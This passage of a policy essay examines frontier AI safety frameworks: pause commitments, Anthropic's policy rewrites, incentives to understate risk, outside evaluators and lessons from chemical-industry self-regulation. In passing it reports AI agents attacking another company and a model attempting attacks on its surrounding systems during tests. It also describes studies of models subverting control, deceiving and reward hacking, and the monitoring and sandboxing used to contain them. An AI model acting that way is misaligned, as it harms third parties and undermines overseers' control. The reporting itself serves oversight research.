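In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. A safety case would supply the proof that most if-then rules lack, but OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases.

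On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages of a model's life. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes to contain models. When employees start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. For models it releases, OpenAI adds protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment. A research model that OpenAI never intends to sell now clearly falls under the first stage.

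The scheme includes at least one measurable standard. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, which an outsider with access could time. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and nobody gave one on June 27.

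## Thresholds without a commitment to stop

OpenAI's staff received the alert on June 27 and could have stopped the ExploitGym test, but they decided not to. A commitment to stop is meant to settle such decisions in advance. Without one, a developer whose model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready has to decide whether to follow its own rule when it has the most to lose by following it.

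### Why a promise made in advance matters

Suppose a developer finds that its new model has crossed a threshold and that the safeguards need three more months. Delaying the launch would cost it $3 billion in sales. Launching now has a 10% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, of which the developer would pay $20 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so everyone else should want the delay. But the developer's own expected loss is $2 billion, so launching now leaves it $1 billion better off on average than delaying.

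Two years earlier, the same developer might have promised to delay. If it saw a one-in-five chance of facing this choice, the promise would cost it $200 million on average, and it might gain more than that by attracting careful customers and safety-minded staff. By the time the choice arises, it has already received those benefits. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the plan that was best in advance is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

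The developer will keep the promise only if breaking it would cost more than $1 billion, for instance through resignations, lost customers or lawsuits. A clear public promise raises that cost because anyone can see when the developer has broken it. A promise to "consider" stopping hardly raises it, since a developer that considers stopping and then launches has kept its word.

Well-meaning managers have the same difficulty. A delay is certain to hurt the company this quarter, while its benefit is avoiding a disaster that, nine times in ten, wouldn't have happened anyway. Managers will find reasons to think the threshold was too low, and sometimes they will be right, because they know more about the model than whoever wrote the rule. Their knowledge is a reason to give them discretion, but it also makes that discretion easy to abuse.

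A third of published frameworks have no conditions for halting development, and most of the promises to stop in the others are hedged. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

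### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop, committing from 2023 to pause whenever its safety measures were inadequate for its models. It described its October 2024 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, and kept that wording in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

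The promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund traced through the versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent the catastrophe. The second version was much looser, and let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

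The first exception would probably never have applied, but the second covered a fairly ordinary situation in a competitive industry. Because the second was in a footnote, many readers took the pause commitment to be binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

Anthropic also removed one of its triggers in October 2024. The original policy automatically required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), reaching that level would now only prompt more testing and faster preparation, because the company had concluded that the abilities it originally had in mind didn't warrant the ASL-3 safeguards. The company may have been right, but outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it had removed the trigger for that reason or because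 the trigger was inconvenient.

The commitment still had some effect. It helped get the ASL-3 protections ready in time for Claude Opus 4, and its more exact provisions made lapses visible. In 2024, for example, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own deadline, a lapse that would not have been detectable if it had only promised to test "regularly".

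### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the general commitment to pause. It divided safeguards into those Anthropic planned to adopt regardless of what its competitors did and those Anthropic recommended for the whole industry. The second group included the more demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing model weights.

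| Version | What Anthropic promised about stopping | Exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | To pause if safeguards were inadequate | An extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | A competitor passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | To delay in two competitive situations | No general commitment outside them |
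| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same | States that Anthropic remains free to pause at other times |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same | Narrows the threshold for AI research |

To make up for the change, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. It also writes a Risk Report every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are and why it has decided to continue. The reports cover internal models too if they pose significantly more risk than those already assessed. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the trust that helps oversee it must both approve the report.

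The Roadmap has produced at least one result that outsiders can assess. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company had met its goal of finding jailbreaks better than its bug bounty participants do, almost three months early. Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. It calls the Roadmap's goals public targets rather than hard commitments, although it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't reach it. Meeting every such goal would not ensure that a company's model is safe enough to release.

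The thresholds have also kept changing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The AI research threshold doesn't apply if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady or slowing trend might just continue. That argument is reasonable, but the timing is awkward, because the narrower definition took effect on July 8, a week before the date for which the next report assessed the company's models.

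### When Anthropic still has to delay

Anthropic's remaining delay commitments depend on its competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, those that cross the AI research threshold.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can already make such an argument, it must delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. A third clause requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is comparable, but doesn't require a delay.

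The clauses don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, or in which Anthropic can't tell how careful the others are. That is probably the normal case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A 2015 rail accident shows how a safety system can cover one approach to a danger but not another. On May 12, an Amtrak train leaving Philadelphia for New York entered a sharp curve at 106 miles per hour, where the limit was 50, and derailed, killing eight people and injuring about 200. The limit was known, but the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the engineer had probably lost track of where he was after hearing radio messages about another train that had been hit by an object.

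Amtrak had equipment that could automatically slow a speeding train, but at this curve it used it only for trains coming from the other direction. Those southbound trains could approach at up to 110 miles per hour, fast enough to derail. Northbound trains were limited to 80 on the approach, and a train entering the curve at 80 would have stayed on the track, so Amtrak relied on the engineer to slow down. That was sensible as long as no engineer went faster than 80. Within days of the accident, Amtrak extended the automatic protection to northbound trains.

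Anthropic's delay commitments also rely on somebody making the right decision wherever the rule doesn't apply. The comparison with Amtrak is generous to Anthropic, because Amtrak left the approach that looked safer unprotected, whereas Anthropic's commitments don't cover the situation it is most likely to face. But the comparison is also harsh, because Amtrak could install its equipment without worrying that a rival railway would benefit.

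### Whether a lone pause would make things worse

Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone may leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence everyone else.

Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival has a 20% chance. If these risks are independent, the combined risk, meaning the chance of at least one disaster, is 28%. A pause might cut the careful developer's risk to 4%. If it also let the rival pull ahead and raised the rival's risk to 30%, the combined risk would rise to about 33%. If the rival's risk rose only to 21%, the combined risk would fall to about 24%.

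So the argument depends on how much one company's pause changes what the others do. It is much stronger for a two-year pause than for a two-month one. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" and that it had changed the policy in preparation.

Another drawback of the argument is that any developer can use it, because a company only needs to believe that it is more responsible than some other company. Anthropic has a better claim than most, judging by its framework grades, but if each company decides that the others are worse, none of them will pause.

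Williams and Freund argue that a pause would also credibly signal that a leading developer considered the danger serious, and might push governments to act. My calculation would otherwise leave out this benefit. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a launch would have the same effect.

Anthropic's other practical reason was that it might not be able to meet its own higher standards. It noted that RAND considers its own highest security level "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. A company that had promised that level would have to stop indefinitely. Anthropic could have avoided this by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said that would have undermined the policy's purpose.

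### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

A promise to stop can also make a company less honest about its models. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic thought its old rules gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended the rewrite in a post.

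In the earlier example, suppose that openly breaking the promise would cost the developer $2 billion, which is enough to make it delay the launch. But the threshold is vague, and outsiders have only a one-in-four chance of realizing it has been crossed if the developer doesn't say so. The expected penalty then falls to $500 million, less than the $1 billion the launch is worth. The developer could therefore break its promise quietly even though it would never do so openly.

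A developer has two obvious remedies. It can help outsiders tell when a model has crossed the threshold, since in this example the incentive disappears once they have a better than even chance of noticing. Or it can arrange to lose less when a model crosses the threshold, as Anthropic did.

The first remedy is hard to apply to some dangers. Anthropic calls the problem a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing didn't show that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

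Events in autumn 2026 tested whether lower stakes would make Anthropic more candid. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) tracks the wording of Anthropic's filings as the company prepared to go public. On November 2, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold. On November 10, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It didn't consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

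This looks like good evidence for Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic declared that it had crossed its most serious threshold before any one model clearly had, and the declaration triggered work on security, monitoring and alignment instead of a pause. Under the old policy, the company would have had much more to lose by making that declaration.

But the declaration was in a document for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors about important risks, so securities law may have prompted the declaration as much as the new policy did.

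Anthropic had also been less candid in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is roughly the threshold. In the private version, it added that it seemed plausible that the overall speedup did exceed that factor. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. The public statement therefore wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

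In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, although most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company hadn't yet crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought Anthropic had crossed it by early November, four days before the company said so. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion and hadn't seen the private report.

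So Anthropic still had reasons to understate a result even without the pause. It had trade secrets to protect, and news that its AI was speeding up AI research was bound to alarm people. METR could detect the understatement because it had seen the private report. That access did more to expose a close call than removing the pause did.

### GovAI's mixed verdict and a harsher one

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, mainly because dropping the pause commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought an honest policy was better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep.

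They considered what Anthropic could do if its safeguards weren't ready in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could use its exception and carry on, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the danger even if they added a lot. They preferred a third option, which was for Anthropic to drop the commitment, explain why and publish more about its risks.

That comparison leaves out the option of a limited promise. Anthropic could have committed, for example, to pausing for up to two months whenever its safeguards weren't ready, which would have given it time to fix many problems without the risk of stopping forever. Williams and Freund do suggest other promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. They also worry that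 other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the Risk Reports.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the policy. Anthropic believes it can push its competitors to behave better by staying among the leaders and behaving responsibly, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that Anthropic's idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate". He also points out, and Amodei accepts, that a company can set a good example from second place. If that is right, Anthropic would lose less influence by falling a few months behind than those who argue against a lone pause assume.

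Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it goes against the company's own interests and sometimes doesn't. An uneven record is a problem for anyone relying on the company's discretion, even if most of its decisions are good.

### OpenAI slows down Astra

OpenAI still had a rule when it faced a similar decision in August 2026. On the night of August 6, it concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, and by the next day it had announced a pause in its less secure work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the company's framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, this may have been the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

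The best argument for having the rule is that it let OpenAI decide quickly. OpenAI had already settled that a model that might break into well-protected systems without help was dangerous enough to justify a delay, so it didn't have to debate the question again.

The pause stopped some work, but work that already met OpenAI's new security standards continued. Eleven days later, OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra workloads to move to more secure systems, and it was moving safety and alignment work first. It wrote that the standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

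OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned training run for longer. The rule doesn't fully explain these decisions. OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which had shown that its research systems weren't secure. It also said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework, which it began to revise.

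It is hard to know what OpenAI would have done about Astra without the rule. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Ignoring its own framework then would have been unusually damaging, so August 2026 was an easy time to keep the promise. The rule would be better tested when there has been no recent accident and a competitor is about to launch.

The framework was also less help in deciding when to restart. OpenAI resumed the large training run on August 28, and four days later it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It had some evidence for this. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cybersecurity restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with tempting chances to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its commercial safeguards, attempted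 such attacks in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI didn't publish a refusal rate that would have kept Astra on hold. If a rule starts a pause automatically but lets the developer end it at will, a very short pause satisfies the rule. OpenAI did at least restrict what it released. It planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, then to more people working on defence. Axios reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, so OpenAI was accepting some drawbacks for its customers as well as for itself.

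### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic slowed down in November 2026 although no rule clearly required it to. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

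Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quoted his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard than it could yet meet. Its old policy would have required something very close to that. The company had just declared its AI research threshold met, but Amodei didn't mention the threshold in his explanation.

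Anthropic's pause is a serious point in favour of discretion. It came nine months after the company dropped its commitment to pause, though critics had feared it never would. Anthropic acted before training the model, when a delay can prevent theft and internal accidents as well as misuse by customers. A rule that covered only launches would have applied much later.

The delay also weakens Anthropic's reason for dropping the commitment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, yet Anthropic accepted the delay without waiting for its competitors to do the same. If it could delay on its own in November, it could probably have kept a standing promise to do so. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since the announcement covered much else, but it doesn't suggest investors saw the delay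 as a disaster.

Outsiders also can't rely on a voluntary delay as they could on a rule. Anthropic chose the standard, how long to delay and when to announce it, which it did after the delay had begun. If it had trained the model on schedule, nobody could have accused it of breaking its word, and most people would never have known that its security fell short of what its leaders wanted.

Amodei seems to see some value in turning these decisions into rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalize. One is already fairly specific. The company will try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be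 built safely.

### Shared thresholds

Late in 2026, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds for AI developers. If several companies had to stop at the same point, each would lose less by stopping, which addresses much of Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. A shared threshold would also be harder for a company to redefine just as its model approached it.

In the earlier example, much of the $3 billion cost of a delay might come from customers who switch to a competitor. Suppose the cost falls to $1 billion if the competitor delays too. The developer's expected loss from launching is still $2 billion, so it now prefers to wait, even if it has not promised to.

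That works only if each company believes the others have stopped. If the developer could secretly continue and take $2 billion of business from its waiting competitor, it would gain $3 billion compared with waiting, which is more than the $2 billion it expects to lose. Its competitor can make the same calculation. Anthropic's clauses already have this problem, because they require "clear" or "strong" evidence about what other companies are doing, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether the clauses apply.

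## Frameworks that nobody outside the company checks or enforces

Companies that agree to stop at a shared threshold need to know whether the others have stopped, and they can't learn that from a rival's published framework. Customers and governments also can't tell from a company's framework whether the company is following it. Someone outside the company has to be able to check, and someone has to be able to act if the company hasn't kept its commitments. In 2025, few frameworks provided for either. The American chemical industry ran a similar system of unchecked promises for more than a decade, and economists have measured how well it worked.

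### What an outsider can check

The main question about an evaluation is whether the developer tried hard enough. A low score can come from a weak model or a half-hearted test, and the developer may prefer not to know which. An outsider can repeat the test with better prompts and tools, or add one that nobody at the company thought of. Doing so takes skill as well as access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

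An outsider can give a second opinion on whether a threshold has been crossed, one less affected by the company's reasons not to declare it crossed. The company may also explain its reasoning better if it knows someone will read it closely. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) published an updated review and said it expected the company to revise the public report along similar lines.

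Safeguards are easier to check, provided an outside auditor chooses what to look at. Suppose a company says it monitors every run in which a model uses tools, but it misses one in ten. An auditor who picks 30 runs at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one unmonitored run (1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96). If the company picks the 30 runs, the auditor may find none.

A promise to pause is the hardest for outsiders to verify. Anyone can see whether a company has launched a product, but the public can't see a training run or a new internal tool. To confirm a pause, an outsider would need to see how the company is using its computers.

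All this requires access well before a launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have usually received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, the company may have used the model internally for months. Testers who see only the model also can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every use of it, or how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the attack on Hugging Face supports it, since a test before release would never have included OpenAI's research model.

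### What the frameworks provide

In SaferAI's study of the twelve published frameworks, seven companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Internal auditors are employees, so they aren't an outside check, but in most industries they report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. They also keep records that an outsider can use later.

The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%. Anthropic scored 75% because it describes such a position in detail, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning something similar. The frameworks often leave unclear who makes the final decision on something like a pause, or who could veto it.

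Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account. Internal use still has some value, but a company that uses its framework only this way can change or ignore it when it becomes inconvenient, and outsiders may not find out.

### Responsible Care

The Bhopal disaster hurt the reputation of the whole American chemical industry, including companies with good safety records. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a program called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

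The program had much in common with today's AI safety frameworks. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they mostly specified which processes companies should have and left companies to choose their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices.

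Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in principle expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so for that reason.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the program in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and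 line of business.

In King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying that membership made firms worse, and more confident that it hadn't helped.

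After 1990, the program's members improved no faster than before, while other firms sped up. Someone who looked only at the members could easily have concluded that the program had contributed to a large success, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half during the decade.

Comparing members with non-members is still difficult because companies choose whether to join. A firm that finds pollution unusually hard to reduce might join to get help, which would make the program look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure on a plant in New Jersey persuades its owner to join, the owner's plant in Louisiana enters the program too, although nothing else has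 changed there.

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's self-regulation program. A study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001 found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with equivalent plants whose owners hadn't joined. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of reductions.

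The exact figure is less certain than it looks. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a somewhat smaller sample and measured pollution relative to plant size. It found no reduction on average, and only some of its analyses showed increases of 7–9%. Both versions found that the program didn't reduce pollution, as did King and Lenox, using a different method.

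King and Lenox suggest that an unchecked promise could make things worse, because if good and bad companies all sign the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart and the bad ones face less pressure to improve. Something similar could happen if customers treat every AI developer with a published framework as responsible.

### Fewer accidents, but not less pollution

The same program may have worked much better against accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller estimate would mean the program did some good without outside certification.

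The difference may arise because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A company therefore has its own reasons to follow good advice about accidents, even if nobody checks. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, AI developers should keep some promises more reliably than others. A developer loses something valuable if a rival steals its model's weights, so it has a selfish reason to protect them. It loses much less when a customer uses the model to hurt strangers, so outside checks would be more useful for misuse safeguards than for weight security.

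### Certification that changed little

From 2005, the association eventually responded to its critics by requiring independent auditors to certify every member, which should have fixed the program's most obvious weakness.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. A small benefit could have gone undetected, but these results give little reason to expect that audits alone will make voluntary promises work.

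The most likely explanation is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, not whether its emissions were low or falling at a particular rate. A company with modest goals could therefore pass. By then, government regulation also covered much of what the program did, so certification had less to add.

An outside check on an AI framework could fail in the same way. If a policy requires only "appropriate" safeguards, an auditor can accurately report that a committee met and decided the safeguards were appropriate, but that report would be almost useless. Audits and clear thresholds are therefore complements too, because an auditor needs a standard to apply, and a standard has more effect when somebody checks whether the company meets it.

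King and Lenox thought self-regulation probably needed "informed outsiders" who could impose penalties. They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which is backed by a government regulator. The institute had twice shown its assessment of a member to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

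### When companies keep their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had formally committed to police their own compliance. Those that had committed were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment.

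The second finding is surprising, but it makes sense if a company under threat promises whatever will end the threat. A company that volunteers a promise is more likely to mean it. Regular inspection might therefore achieve more than an occasional large penalty, although the study doesn't show that penalties are useless. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

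They also found that facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises. If AI companies behave the same way, voluntary frameworks will work best at the developers that were already fairly careful, and outsiders will need to watch the rest most closely.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work in their offices for longer than a single test. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The six evaluators have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

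Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that an evaluator can see this material and tell the public what it implies. For this to work, the evaluator has to be credible, so Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasizes that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. METR may say that Anthropic has required redactions and whether its findings depend on them.

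Those redactions can be extensive. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it didn't want to reveal information that could speed up other developers. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

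Redaction was a much smaller problem in an earlier exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That report was about whether AI agents might misbehave inside the companies, which is probably less commercially sensitive than how fast a company's research is progressing. Anthropic's most serious threshold depends on the speed of research, so outsiders may see the least evidence for judgements about that threshold.

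A month before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) concluded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thought METR had too few people for the job and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

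It is true that METR lacks authority over Anthropic. It can find a problem and publish its opinion, but it can't stop a training run, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. The complaint about METR's independence is a fair warning, but METR has already publicly questioned Anthropic's judgement that its July models hadn't crossed the AI research threshold. Even so, a company can tolerate one awkward review more easily than a series, and METR's independence will be clearer once it has told Anthropic something that would be very expensive to act on.

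### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each will work within an agreed scope and publish its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Apollo's project is the longer of the two whose length is public. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them, whether training encourages such subversion, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last question matters because OpenAI's monitors read models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI's own tests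 capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

OpenAI also agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right is valuable because, when an evaluator reports that it found no problem, readers need to know whether it was free to choose where to look.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilot, but he also thought it fell short of Altman's pledge. He hoped it would lead to fuller access.

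Short visits are reasonable for reviewing a set of tests, as Transluce is doing, but less so for watching how a company behaves. Warning signs appeared for about eight weeks, from late May to July 20, before OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack. A six-week visit that began at a random point in the year would have had about a one-in-four chance of overlapping with that period. Even an evaluator who was present might have been assigned to something else.

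### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have made parts of a framework compulsory. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice, which includes a safety and security chapter on severe risks. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

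The New York law is weaker than the bill the state's legislature passed in June 2025. That bill banned large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The final version drops the ban, follows California's law closely and reduces the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

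| Part | EU code, safety and security chapter | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
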